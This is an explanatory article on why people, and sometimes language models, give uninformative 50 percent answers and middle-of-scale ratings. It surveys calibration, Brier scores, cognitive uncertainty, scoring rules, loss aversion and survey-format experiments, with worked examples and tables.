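# Uninformative 50 Percent Answers and Middle-of-the-Scale Ratings from People and Language Models

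## What a 50 percent answer can mean

Researchers who study beliefs often ask for them as probabilities from 0 to 100 percent, such as the chance that you will lose your job, that share prices will rise, or that the answer you just gave is correct. Economists ask households such questions, forecasting tournaments score people on their answers, and AI developers now put the questions to language models. People answer 50 percent too often, and ratings have a related tendency to drift toward the middle of the scale. Some of these middle answers report a belief while others stand in for "I don't know", and you can't tell which from the number alone.

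A woman might say 50 percent when asked for the chance that a coin will land heads, and 50 percent again when asked for the chance that a patient with a rare disease she has never heard of will be alive in five years. When she answers about the coin, she is rejecting 20 and 80, and she would give another number if she thought the coin was weighted. Her answer about the disease doesn't rule out any number, since for all she knows the chance of survival could be 5 percent or 95 percent. An answer is *uninformative* when the respondent would have given it whatever she believed, or with no belief at all.

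With enough answers of that sort, the histogram bar at exactly 50 stands far above the bars around it. This excess is the *50-percent heap*, which psychologists also call a blip. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, attribute it to people carrying the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty" over into a numerical answer, an idea that came from experiments by Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, points out that taking every 50 at face value biases any average, while deleting them all discards the answers of people who really do think the chances are even. Other numbers can also be uninformative, though researchers look at 50 first.

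### Chance and not knowing

The coin answer is about chance and the disease answer is about ignorance, but that isn't quite the whole difference. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ulkumen, 2011) separates epistemic uncertainty, which people attribute to missing knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which they attribute to chance in the event itself. More information can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but with chance, people can at most learn the odds. In ordinary speech, people tend to say "I am 90 percent sure" about what they know and "there's a 90 percent chance" about how things might turn out.

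But epistemic uncertainty can produce an informative number near 50. Fox and Ulkumen open with President Obama's account of the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's suspected hideout. Obama called bin Laden's presence there "a 55/45 situation". Whether bin Laden was in the compound was not a matter of chance, but the figure was based on a good deal of intelligence work, and better evidence would have changed it. Similarly, when a coin has landed but is hidden under someone's hand, the outcome is a fact the guesser doesn't know, and 50 is as well founded as it was before the toss.

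The meaning of a 50 percent answer depends on how much the person knows. Fox and Ulkumen use two scales, one for the judged probability and one for how much the person feels they know. A coin flip and an unfamiliar disease both get 50 percent on the first scale but are at opposite ends of the second. A survey that asks only for a probability misses this difference.

An old problem about urns shows that people distinguish between knowing that the odds are even and not knowing the odds, a difference that an answer of 50 percent leaves out. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. The natural answer for the chance of drawing red is 50 percent for both urns, yet most people strongly prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever color they pick.

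Fox and Ulkumen expect answers to move toward one divided by the number of options as people feel less knowledgeable. The uninformative answer is therefore 50 percent only when a question has two options, such as yes or no. For each outcome of a soccer match that can end in a win, a draw or a loss, it is about 33 percent.

Both chance and ignorance may lead people to answer 50 percent, and the figures in a research draft, *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty*, do not clearly show which does so more often. In the larger of two studies, about 200 online participants each judged questions from six of twelve topics and rated how far the answers depended on knowledge or on luck. Exact 50s made up 37 to 49 percent of the answers on baseball, football and soccer, which participants rated as the most chancy topics, and 4 to 9 percent on geography, population and oceans. For rain,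 which participants rated only somewhat less chancy than sport, the share was just 16 percent. In the smaller study, of 36 self-described basketball fans, it was 18 percent for basketball and 20 percent for geography. The larger study probably found more 50s on sport because many of its participants did not follow the teams, so they had both ignorance and chance as reasons to answer 50.

### Rounding and the pull of the middle

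A 50 can also come from *rounding*, which means reporting a nearby round number instead of the belief itself, as when someone who thinks 46 says 50. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) asked 1,255 older Americans without dementia about the chance of developing it, then asked whether each answer was exact or rounded. Those who had rounded could then give a more exact number or a range. Of the people who first said 50, 27.9 percent called the answer exact, 23.6 percent had rounded from a single number, and 47.6 percent gave a range.

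That last figure is weak evidence that 50 means "don't know", because 46.5 percent of the whole sample also had a range in mind. People who said 50 were barely vaguer than anyone else. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, found a clearer difference. They asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether each number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. Respondents explained 50 as "don't know" more often than they did other numbers. The "don't know" probabilities were also worse measurements, with weaker links to the respondents' age and diseases. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A person who gives a range of 40 to 60 may know quite a lot, so a range is a weaker sign of ignorance than saying "don't know". Nearly everyone is also vague about dementia, so people who say 50 can't be much vaguer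 than the rest.

*Central tendency bias* is the pull of ratings or estimates toward the middle of the scale, or toward the average of recent cases. Perception researchers have long known that people overestimate the small stimuli in a range and underestimate the large ones. *Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference* describes this effect as strikingly similar across the senses. When people reproduce a length of time, the bias can distort their estimates by up to 60 percent, according to *Temporal Context affects interval timing at the perceptual level*. A textbook from Texas Wesleyan University describes evaluators who use only the middle of the scale when rating employees, and suggests they may do so because they have little experience with the person, are lazy, or fear discriminating among employees.

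Central tendency bias loses less information than the heap at 50. A rater who compresses the range from 10 to 90 into 30 to 70 still puts the cases in the right order, and an analyst who knows about the compression can rescale the ratings. If the rater answers 50 every time, there is no order to recover.

### Three things people call hedging

The common word "hedging" is too broad. It can mean a number near the middle, such as 50 or 55. It can mean a tie or a middle rating, as when someone comparing two essays marks them equal or gives both a 3 out of 5. It can also mean cautious wording, such as "possibly" or "it may be that". Each of these can easily occur without the others. A doctor can say "I can't be certain, but" and then give a figure of 95 percent, and a bookmaker can quote even odds without any cautious wording.

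A 50 percent forecast and a tie between two essays also need different checks. Anyone can score the forecast once the outcome is known. No later event can settle the tie, and it is ambiguous from the start because the rater may have found the essays equal or may have been unable to judge either.

Probabilities expressed in words are even harder to interpret. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or from 20 to 80 percent. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people in which readers who saw numbers instead of words distinguished low from high probabilities better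 and were less prone to the fifty-fifty blip, a surplus of 50 percent answers.

One advantage of words over numbers is that they can show that a likelihood is unknown. The 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq reserved "may be" and "suggest" for cases where the analysts could not assess the likelihood. A scale from 0 to 100 has no such option, so a respondent without an opinion has to pick a number.

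### Why good calibration is not enough

Researchers usually judge a set of probabilities first by its *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. *Resolution* is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not.

The *Brier score* reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He counted the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice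 those from today's formula.

Suppose three forecasters predict the same ten events, five of which happen. The first says 50 percent for every event. The second says 80 percent for five events, four of which happen, and 20 percent for the other five, one of which happens. The third says 80 percent for the five events that happen and 20 percent for the five that don't.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
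|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80 and 20, right eight times in ten | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 80 and 20, right every time | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The columns fit together by a standard identity, which MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives with the signs reversed:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty here is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of events that happened. If five out of ten happened, it is 0.25, whatever the forecasts were. Resolution and calibration error both depend on grouping the events by the forecast they received. Resolution is the squared gap between the share of each group's events that happened and *f*, averaged over all the events. Calibration error is the same average with the group's forecast in place of *f*.

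The forecaster who always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, because half of those events happened. The forecaster who was right every time is worse calibrated, because events given 80 percent happened 100 percent of the time. But that forecaster has a better Brier score, 0.04 against 0.25, where lower is better. Someone who checked only calibration would therefore choose the forecaster whose answers give no information about which events will happen.

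This depends on about half of the events happening. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A constant forecast of 50 percent would again score 0.25, but it would be poorly calibrated, since events given 50 percent happened only 30 percent of the time. A constant forecast of 30 percent would be well calibrated and score 0.21, but it would be just as uninformative. The actual forecasts in the example scored just under 0.10 in today's units. Brier warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones generally lie near the two ends of the scale.

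An analyst also cannot make an empty answer informative afterwards. If events that a forecaster puts at 60 percent keep happening 80 percent of the time, the analyst can relabel the 60s as 80s. But if every answer is 50, relabeling gives every event the same new number, which still doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones. Zhu and Ebert write in notes on forecast verification that statistical correction can always fix calibration, which they call reliability, but cannot improve resolution.

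The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they believe, so it does not push people toward 50. Brier wanted this property to stop forecasters from "hedging" in yet another sense, reporting whatever would score well. A 50 can still be attractive because it carries no risk, since its penalty is 0.25 whatever happens, as MacKay notes. Someone who thinks the chance lies anywhere from 30 to 80 percent and answers 60 can expect a penalty of 0.30 if the true chance is 30 percent, while answering 50 caps the penalty at 0.25. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), a study of how stories affect probability judgments, gives the general result that 50 is the best report for people who guard against the worst case, whenever they consider 50 itself a plausible value.

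### Ratings and probabilities in language models

Middle answers matter to AI developers partly because human judgments go into training. Developers show a rater a prompt and two responses and ask which is better, sometimes with a scale for how much better and sometimes with the option of a *tie*. They use the resulting *preference data* to train a *reward model*, usually a language model altered to output a single score, adjusting it until the responses raters preferred score higher than the ones they rejected. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual formula for turning the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response. The language model in training then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some developers have another language model, called an *LLM judge*, make the comparisons instead of people.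 In either case, the data record a tie the same way whether the rater understood neither response or studied both.

Researchers can also get probabilities from language models, in two ways. They can ask the model to write a number, such as "70 percent", which is its *stated confidence*, or they can calculate one from its token probabilities. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Suppose a researcher asks a yes-or-no question and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.62 and "No" 0.31, with the rest spread over other tokens. Counting only those two, the probability of "Yes" is 67 percent. A model can write "50 percent" about a statement even when its token probabilities strongly favor one answer. Token probabilities also have limits, because some companies do not release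 them, and when a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning has often already reached a "Yes" or "No", which pushes the probability of "Yes" close to 0 or 1.

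## Theories of why answers move to the middle

Suppose 100 people believe that an event has a 90 percent chance, and their answers average 74. All 100 may have said 74, in which case the answers are compressed toward the middle. Or 60 may have said 90 and the other 40 said 50, in which case there is a heap at 50 percent but most answers match what people believe. A researcher has to look at the individual answers to see which happened.

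Psychologists and economists have at least six explanations for why a respondent's answer is closer to the middle of the scale than her belief or the evidence in front of her would put it. Several can be true at once, even of the same person. But they differ in whether they predict that answers will pile up at the midpoint, and in what a researcher would have to change to shift the answers.

### Bayesian shrinkage

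A person's impression of a probability is usually noisy, in the sense that she would have come up with a somewhat different number on another day. If she also knows roughly what such probabilities tend to be, she can do better than report her raw impression. Her best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × impression + (1 − *w*) × prior mean

*w* = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

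The prior mean is her guess before looking at the case. The prior variance measures how much such cases differ from each other, and the noise variance measures how much her impression of a single case would vary if she judged it repeatedly. The formula is exact for normal distributions and a fair approximation on a percentage scale, except near the ends.

Suppose a teacher is estimating the chance that a student will pass an exam. Among her students, these chances average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, so the prior variance is 400. Her impression of this student is 80 percent. If the noise in her impressions also has a standard deviation of 20 points, *w* is 0.5 and her estimate is 65 percent. If she knows the student well and the noise is only 10 points, *w* is 0.8 and her estimate is 74 percent. If the noise is 40 points, her estimate is 56 percent.

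This kind of compression makes the teacher's ratings more accurate. When *w* is one half, shrinking her impressions cuts her average squared error from 400 to 200, because many of the students who strike her as an 80 are really lower.

Shrinkage pulls estimates toward the prior mean, so it predicts that the target will shift when the typical case does. If her students' chances averaged 85 percent, an impression of 80 percent would move up to 82.5. Experiments on perception fit this prediction, since people's estimates drift toward the average of what they have recently seen or heard.

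Shrinkage can also explain why people overestimate how well they did on difficult tasks yet believe they did worse than others, as Moore and Healy report in *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008). On easy tasks, both errors reverse. On a difficult task, someone who expected a score of 5 out of 10 and got 2 might guess 3 for herself. She knows even less about how other people did, so her guess for them might stay closer to 5, at 4, which means she overestimates her own score but still ranks herself below them.

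Shrinkage alone rarely produces an answer of exactly 50. That requires a respondent whose prior mean is 50 and whose impression is uninformative, so that *w* is zero. For other respondents, shrinkage narrows the range of their answers.

### Doubt about one's own reasoning

People can have all the facts they need and still be unsure what to make of them. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, argue that this doubt also pulls answers inward. Their model has the same shape as shrinkage, but the noise is in the person's thinking:

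average answer = λ × best answer + (1 − λ) × default

The default is the answer a person would give without thinking about the problem. The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and falls as the person's reasoning gets noisier, as it does on harder problems.

Enke and Graeber tested this on 500 online participants with a standard puzzle. A computer picks bag A or bag B with known odds, say 70 to 30. Bag A holds 75 red and 25 blue balls, and bag B holds the reverse. The computer draws a red ball, and participants estimate the chance that it picked bag A. The puzzle requires no outside knowledge, and Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives 87.5 percent. After each answer, participants said how certain they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of their own. Cognitive uncertainty is 100 percent minus that certainty.

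More uncertain participants responded less to the evidence. When the correct answer rose by 10 points, answers rose by about 7 points among people with no cognitive uncertainty and by about 5 among people with 50 percent uncertainty. On the fitted line, when the correct answer is 90, the first group's average answer is about 83 and the second group's is about 70. Enke and Graeber also estimated from the data that the default was 52 percent.

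This correlation alone does not show that uncertainty moves answers toward the middle, because some people may just be bad at the puzzle and know it. In another version, Enke and Graeber made the problems harder by writing the numbers as arithmetic, without changing the facts. In a companion experiment on gambles, for example, a 10 percent chance became "(7×6/2 − 11)%". Cognitive uncertainty in the puzzle rose by 48 percent, and the answers moved further toward the middle. If people gave middling answers only because they lacked information, the answers would not have changed.

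The model does not settle why even people who reported no doubt moved only 7 points for every 10. Either the question does not capture all of their doubt, or something else is also compressing their answers. Enke and Graeber also say they have no general theory of where the default comes from.

They also accept two readings of their equation. A person may blend her reasoning with the default every time, or she may reason properly with probability λ and otherwise give up and answer at random, around an average equal to the default. With a best answer of 90, a default of 50 and λ at 0.6, both readings give an average of 74, as in the example of the 100 people. Blending compresses the answers, while giving up produces a heap at 50 if the people who give up mostly say 50, and scattered answers if they don't.

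### Equal shares for each listed outcome

Someone who knows nothing about a question can give every possible answer the same probability, so an uninformative answer is 50 percent only when there are two options. Psychologists call this starting point an *ignorance prior*.

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) showed that the wording of a question can change how many possible outcomes people consider. Asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week suggests two outcomes, that Sunday is hotter or that it isn't. Asking how likely it is that next week's hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day. The event is the same in both questions, but people's answers leaned toward one half with the first wording and toward one seventh with the second.

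People who know something also start from equal shares, and then adjust too little. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* puts this into a model that adds together the support a person sees for the event and a term for her prior belief. In its simplest form, with *n* listed outcomes, the model is

answer = *w* × support + (1 − *w*) / *n*

Suppose a person would put the chance for Sunday at 20 percent from what she knows about the weather, and *w*, the weight she gives to an even split among the possible outcomes, is one half. She will say 35 percent if she has two outcomes in mind and about 17 percent if she has seven.

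Experts show the effect too. Analysts who interview them usually choose the list of events, and *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports that the experts' probabilities are systematically biased toward an even split over that list.

Rewording a question to change its list of outcomes distinguishes an ignorance prior from Bayesian shrinkage. An ignorance prior changes with the list, but the prior mean in the shrinkage formula should stay the same, because rewording doesn't change anyone's experience of hot Sundays. A question with three outcomes also shows whether someone is dividing 100 equally among the outcomes, which gives about 33, or using "fifty-fifty" to mean "who knows", which still gives 50.

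The evidence for equal shares is good but not entirely consistent. Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans, according to Peer Community In, a peer-review service. In their manuscript, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, they conclude that the effect is real but depends more on context than they had expected. Enke and Graeber raised the number of possible outcomes in their experiments from two to ten without changing the correct answers. If the default were one divided by the number of outcomes, answers should have fallen, most of all among uncertain participants, but the results were mixed.

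Dividing the probability equally between yes and no gives exactly 50 percent, so this theory predicts a cluster of answers at 50 from respondents who know nothing about the question. It also predicts that respondents who know a little will give answers compressed toward 50.

### Payment that rewards caution

Experimenters often pay people for accurate probabilities, usually with a *quadratic scoring rule*, which converts the Brier score into money. Suppose a person reports probability *r* and receives $100 × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] if the event happens and $100 × [1 − *r*²] if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is *p*, her average payment is highest where its slope is zero, which gives *p*(1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*)*r*, so *r* = *p*. A person who wants the most money on average therefore reports the probability she believes.

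But this assumes she cares only about the average. Most people are risk-averse, which means that an extra dollar is worth less to them when they already have more. A common way to model this is to measure the value of money, its *utility*, by its square root. Writing *A* for the payment if the event happens and *B* for the payment if it doesn't, the best report now satisfies

*p*(1 − *r*) / √*A* = (1 − *p*)*r* / √*B*

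If she believes 80 percent and reports 80 percent, *A* is larger than *B*, so the left side is smaller than the right and she gains by lowering *r*. The two sides are equal when *r* is about 74 percent.

| Report | Paid if it happens | Paid if it doesn't | Average payment | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $96.00 | $36.00 | $84.00 | 9.04 |
| 74 | $93.24 | $45.24 | $83.64 | 9.07 |
| 50 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 | 8.66 |

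She gives up 36 cents on average to raise her worst payment by more than nine dollars.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that, quite generally, a risk-averse person's answer to a yes-or-no question lies between 50 and her belief, and that it gets closer to 50 the more risk-averse she is. The answer never reaches 50 unless her belief is 50, so this kind of risk aversion pulls answers toward the middle without creating a heap of them at exactly 50.

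With three outcomes, risk aversion predicts different answers than blending beliefs with equal shares does. In an example by Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller that uses another scoring rule, a risk-averse person who believes the chances are 30, 5 and 65 percent reports about 35, 14 and 51. She raises the 30 past the equal share of 33 because she is moving money from the likely outcome to both of the others. Someone who blended beliefs with equal shares might raise the 30 toward 33 but never past it.

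#### Loss aversion and the sure payment

Experimenters who pay participants by the quadratic scoring rule find that answers cluster at 50 percent. Offerman and Palley (2015), in *Lossed in translation*, explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. They count any payment below what the person expected as a loss. A report of 50 pays the same whatever happens, so it is the only report that rules out a loss.

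Subtracting the sure payment from every amount makes a report of 50 worth zero. In Offerman and Palley's units, a person who believes 70 percent and reports 70 then gains 0.64 if the event happens and loses 0.96 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.16. But if losses weigh 2.4 times as much as gains to her, the same gamble is worth −0.17, and she is better off reporting 50.

In the simplest version of the model, someone who weighs losses *k* times as heavily as gains reports exactly 50 percent for every belief between 1/(1 + *k*) and *k*/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 2.4, close to the average of earlier estimates, this range is 29 to 71 percent. People also report stronger beliefs as closer to 50 percent than they are, so someone with a belief of 80 percent reports about 63.

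Offerman and Palley tested this at the University of Amsterdam. Participants judged the chance that a random whole number from 0 to 100 would fall at or below a stated limit, so they could work out the right answer exactly. Over 20 rounds with different limits, 50 was the right answer about 5 percent of the time. Under the standard rule, 39.8 percent of reports were 50, and six of the 45 participants said 50 in every round. The share of 50s was 62.2 percent when the true chance was about 45 or 55 percent. In another group, under a modified rule that divided losses by 3.7, 10.1 percent of reports were 50, and average reports almost matched the true chances.

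These people knew the odds, so ignorance about the event cannot explain their heap of 50s. The result is strong evidence that payment can create empty 50s. It is weaker evidence for loss aversion in particular, because dividing the losses by 3.7 makes every other report more profitable compared with 50, which would tempt people away from 50 whatever their reason for choosing it. Offerman and Palley also tried adjusting the rule to each person's own loss aversion, which they measured with a choice between coin flips. If loss aversion were the only cause, this should have worked better than one correction for everybody. It did slightly worse, with 16.0 percent of reports at 50, though the difference was not significant. Offerman and Palley suspect that a single choice measures loss aversion too roughly.

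Experimenters can remove the effect of risk aversion by fixing two prizes and letting a more accurate report raise the chance of winning the larger one. Sandroni and Shmaya show that this rewards honesty whatever a person's attitude to risk, because her only way to do better is to make the larger prize more likely. Enke and Graeber paid for their bag puzzles this way and still found compression. They also found it in stock market forecasts, for which they paid nothing. Risk aversion therefore can't be the only cause, although Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found that explaining such a payment rule in detail can itself draw people toward the middle.

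### Random error

Random error alone can make answers look as if something had pulled them to the middle. A person with perfectly calibrated beliefs might report each one 20 points too high or too low, with equal chance. She can't answer below 0 or above 100, which makes some of her errors toward the ends of the scale smaller, so her answers for beliefs near the ends are closer to the middle on average than the beliefs themselves.

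| Belief | Possible answers | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 or 30 | 15 |
| 30 | 10 or 50 | 30 |
| 50 | 30 or 70 | 50 |
| 70 | 50 or 90 | 70 |
| 90 | 70 or 100 | 85 |

Errors can make a person's average answers too moderate near both ends of a scale, even if she isn't cautious and has no default answer in mind. On a scale from 0 to 100, an answer that should be 90 has more room for error below it than above it.

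The same person looks overconfident if an analyst sorts her answers by what she said instead of what she believed. Suppose each of the five beliefs is equally common. Whenever she answers 90, her real belief is 70, so only 70 percent of those events happen. When she answers 100, 90 percent happen. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) used this idea in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* to explain why two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about human judgment. One group looked at what people said for each objective probability and found them too timid, while the other looked at how often events happened for each stated probability and found them too bold. Random error around perfectly good judgments can produce both patterns.

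Any claim that people or language models answer "too close to the middle" therefore depends on which way the analyst sorted the data, and researchers should rule out noise before looking for a motive.

Symmetric error, which is as likely to be high as low, can pull the average answer toward the middle of the scale without moving the median. If people believe 90, cutting off their errors at 100 lowers the average, but half of their answers will still be at or above 90. Enke and Graeber plotted medians, and those of the more uncertain participants were clearly compressed. Symmetric error can't account for that, though it probably contributes to the compression in averages.

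Random error also doesn't explain a heap at 50. It spreads out any existing heap and, because answers can't go below 0 or above 100, piles up answers at those two ends. Someone who clicks anywhere on the scale without reading the question will average 50 over many questions but will seldom choose 50.

### The cheapest acceptable answer

A respondent may also say 50 because she doesn't want to work out a better answer. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick (1991) called this *satisficing*, a word Herbert Simon coined for settling on an option that is good enough. To answer a question properly, a person has to understand it, search her memory, combine what she finds into a judgment, and fit the judgment to the scale. Someone who is tired or bored may take these steps carelessly, or skip the searching and judging and choose an answer that will look reasonable. Krosnick expected satisficing to be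 more common with difficult questions and among people with less ability or motivation.

On a probability scale, 50 is an obvious choice because nobody is likely to challenge it. Under the payments described above, a person also loses little by choosing it. If the most she can earn is $1, always answering 50 earns her 75 cents. If she works out that her belief is 80 percent and reports that, she earns 84 cents on average. If her belief turns out to be 60 percent, she gains only one cent over answering 50. In a survey that doesn't pay for accuracy, her only reward for thinking is the satisfaction of having done it properly.

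Satisficing should produce a heap of identical answers, because a person who doesn't think about the question has no belief to mix with the middle. The heap need not be at 50, however, since choosing "don't know", if the questionnaire offers it, or repeating the previous answer may take even less effort.

In this theory, unlike the others, answers depend on effort, so empty answers should be quick, more common late in a long questionnaire, and rarer when accuracy pays more. Risk aversion doesn't predict that higher pay makes them rarer. With square-root utility, the best report for a belief of 80 percent is 74 percent at any stake. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that for people whose relative risk aversion rises with the amount at stake, larger payments push reports closer to 50 percent.

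Laziness doesn't fully explain the results of the experiments on cognitive uncertainty. Enke and Graeber paid far more than participants on such platforms usually earn and turned away more than half of the applicants for failing checks of attention and understanding, yet the remaining participants still gave answers compressed toward the middle. How long people spent on the study also had little to do with how uncertain they were. But the participants were a selected group, and satisficing may well be more common among people who answer a long household survey without pay.

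### Where to expect a heap

The table lists loss aversion separately from risk aversion, because only loss aversion produces a heap.

| Explanation | Heap at exactly 50? | What should move the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian shrinkage | Only if people know nothing and expect 50 | A different average among familiar cases |
| Cognitive uncertainty | Only if people give up and say 50 | Harder reasoning with the same facts |
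| Ignorance prior | Yes, for two outcomes and no knowledge | Listing more outcomes |
| Risk aversion | No | Paying in chances of a prize |
| Loss aversion | Yes | Shrinking the losses |
| Random error | No | Using medians in place of averages |
| Satisficing | Yes, if 50 is the easiest answer | Less fatigue, or more reward for effort |

The heap of answers in the middle almost certainly has more than one cause. Participants in Amsterdam produced one even though they could calculate every answer, so a heap doesn't require ignorance about the event. Most surveys of economic expectations don't pay for accuracy, so scoring rules can't have caused the heaps found there. A researcher can't tell from a heap's size alone whether people lacked knowledge, wanted a safe payment or had stopped trying.

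An analyst can sometimes undo the compression that payment causes. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues developed a correction in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*. They first ask each person about events with known probabilities. If someone says 74 whenever the chance is 80, a later answer of 74 about an unknown event probably reflects a belief of 80. The method worked for reports other than 50, but it can't recover the original belief when a person reports several different beliefs as 50.

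## Experiments on how people are asked

Researchers can test explanations for the heap of answers at 50 percent by randomly assigning people to be asked about the same events in different ways. The groups should know about the same amount, so if one group says 50 far more often, the difference must come from how they were asked.

The study of middle answers began with judgments of measurable quantities, such as the length of an arm movement. In 1910 the psychologist Harry Hollingworth described how these judgments drift toward the middle of the range, and named this the central tendency of judgment. Mandel and Irwin cite Hollingworth as a forerunner and borrow a distinction from a later psychologist, E. C. Poulton. Poulton used "regression" only for drift caused by variable judgments. He called the drift "response contraction" when people start from the middle of the scale and adjust too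 little, and his remedy was to have them start from the ends.

In experiments like Hollingworth's, researchers know the right answer because they can measure the movement. Nobody knows a particular woman's chance of dying from breast cancer, but most women die of something else, so if a large share of them say 50 percent, many of those answers must be too high.

### An open question or a visible scale

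Surveys about relatively unlikely events, including deaths from breast cancer and smoking, had shown a surplus of answers at 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin suspected that the cause was the open question format, in which respondents come up with their own number from 0 to 100. In two studies, they instead offered people a scale with explicit response options, and the surplus vanished.

They attribute the surplus of 50s to the phrase "fifty-fifty". A respondent looking at a row of numbers can more easily see that 50 is a quantity, larger than 40 and smaller than 60. Whatever the exact mechanism, the result rules out the simplest explanation, that everyone who answered 50 believed the chances were even, because a belief about breast cancer shouldn't depend on the layout of the answer form.

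*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) compared three answer formats in an online survey of a nationally representative Dutch sample. Respondents were randomly assigned to a format and asked about the chances of dying, getting the flu and other health events. Some answered an open question with a number, some clicked on a line running from 0 to 100 percent, and some clicked on the same line and then saw a magnifier. Both versions of the line produced fewer 50s than the open question, especially among people with low numeracy (little skill with numbers such as percentages).

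The line also reduced answers of 0 and 100, which the fifty-fifty explanation doesn't account for, since that phrase wouldn't lead anyone to give those answers. A simpler possibility is that people who have to produce a number tend to pick a familiar one, while people who click on a line can click anywhere.

Some of the missing 50s may be near misses. *Touching beliefs*, a study of touchscreen surveys, compared a slider with a method that uses beans to express chances. Someone aiming for 50 on a slider may stop at 49 by mistake, so the researchers widened each of the points 0, 50 and 100 on the slider by 2.5 percentage points to make the comparison fair. Counting only exact 50s will make a slider look better than it is.

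The Dutch survey gives some reason to think that the line made answers more useful and didn't only scatter the 50s. Answers in all three formats correlated with people's health behavior and health outcomes, and where the formats differed, the lines did slightly better. Respondents rated the survey highest when they used the plain line, so the magnifier seems to have been unnecessary. The survey is decent evidence for a visible scale, but the gain in accuracy was much less clear than the drop in 50s.

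### Wordings and people that produce more 50s

How often people answer 50 depends on the wording of the question as well as the answer format. *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) compared two ways of asking about a risk in a large sample of adolescents and adults. A singular question is about one person, for example "What is the chance that you will have a car accident this year?" A distributional question is about a population, for example "What percentage of people your age will have a car accident this year?" People said 50 less often when the question was distributional.

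This fits the idea that some people answer 50 percent because they have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind, since it is a natural reply to the question about you and an odd reply to the one about a percentage of people. But the second question may also be easier, because someone might have a fair idea of how many drivers crash each year but no idea whether she will be one of them. The change of wording can't separate these explanations because it changes both what people need to know and how they would phrase their answers.

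People also answered "50 percent" more often when they felt they had less control over the event. Children, adults with less education, and people with weaker numeracy gave that answer more often too. These comparisons between people are weaker evidence about cause than the comparisons between formats, because researchers can't assign people a level of education.

In a 2012 survey, Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked people whether they knew the chances. People with less education or numeracy said 50 more often, and their greater tendency to say they didn't know helped to explain this link statistically. Apparently they said 50 to express that they didn't know, not simply because percentages confused them. They had less idea of the answer or were more willing to admit it.

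The follow-up question is also a remedy, because it lets researchers identify which answers to distrust while keeping the informative 50s. It works for numbers other than 50 too. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has used follow-up questions for the same purpose.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

In 2002, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues published two procedures for correcting answers to open questions when it is too late to add a scale. Both estimate how many people would have said 50 on a numeric scale, then redistribute the surplus 50s. The researchers tested the procedures on some of their own earlier data, then applied them to the judgments of experts on groundwater pollution and on bioremediation, the use of microbes and other organisms to clean up contamination.

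In a simplified, made-up example, 50 of 200 people answer "50 percent" to an open question about a risk. Based on earlier comparisons, the analyst expects that only 20 of them would have said 50 on a numeric scale, so the surplus is 30. The analyst spreads those 30 over the remaining answers in proportion to how common they are. For instance, 60 of the other 150 people (40 percent) said "10 percent", so 12 of the 30 are moved to that answer.

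| Answer | People who gave it | Change | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | +12 | 72 |
| 30 | 50 | +10 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | −30 | 20 |
| 70 | 25 | +5 | 30 |
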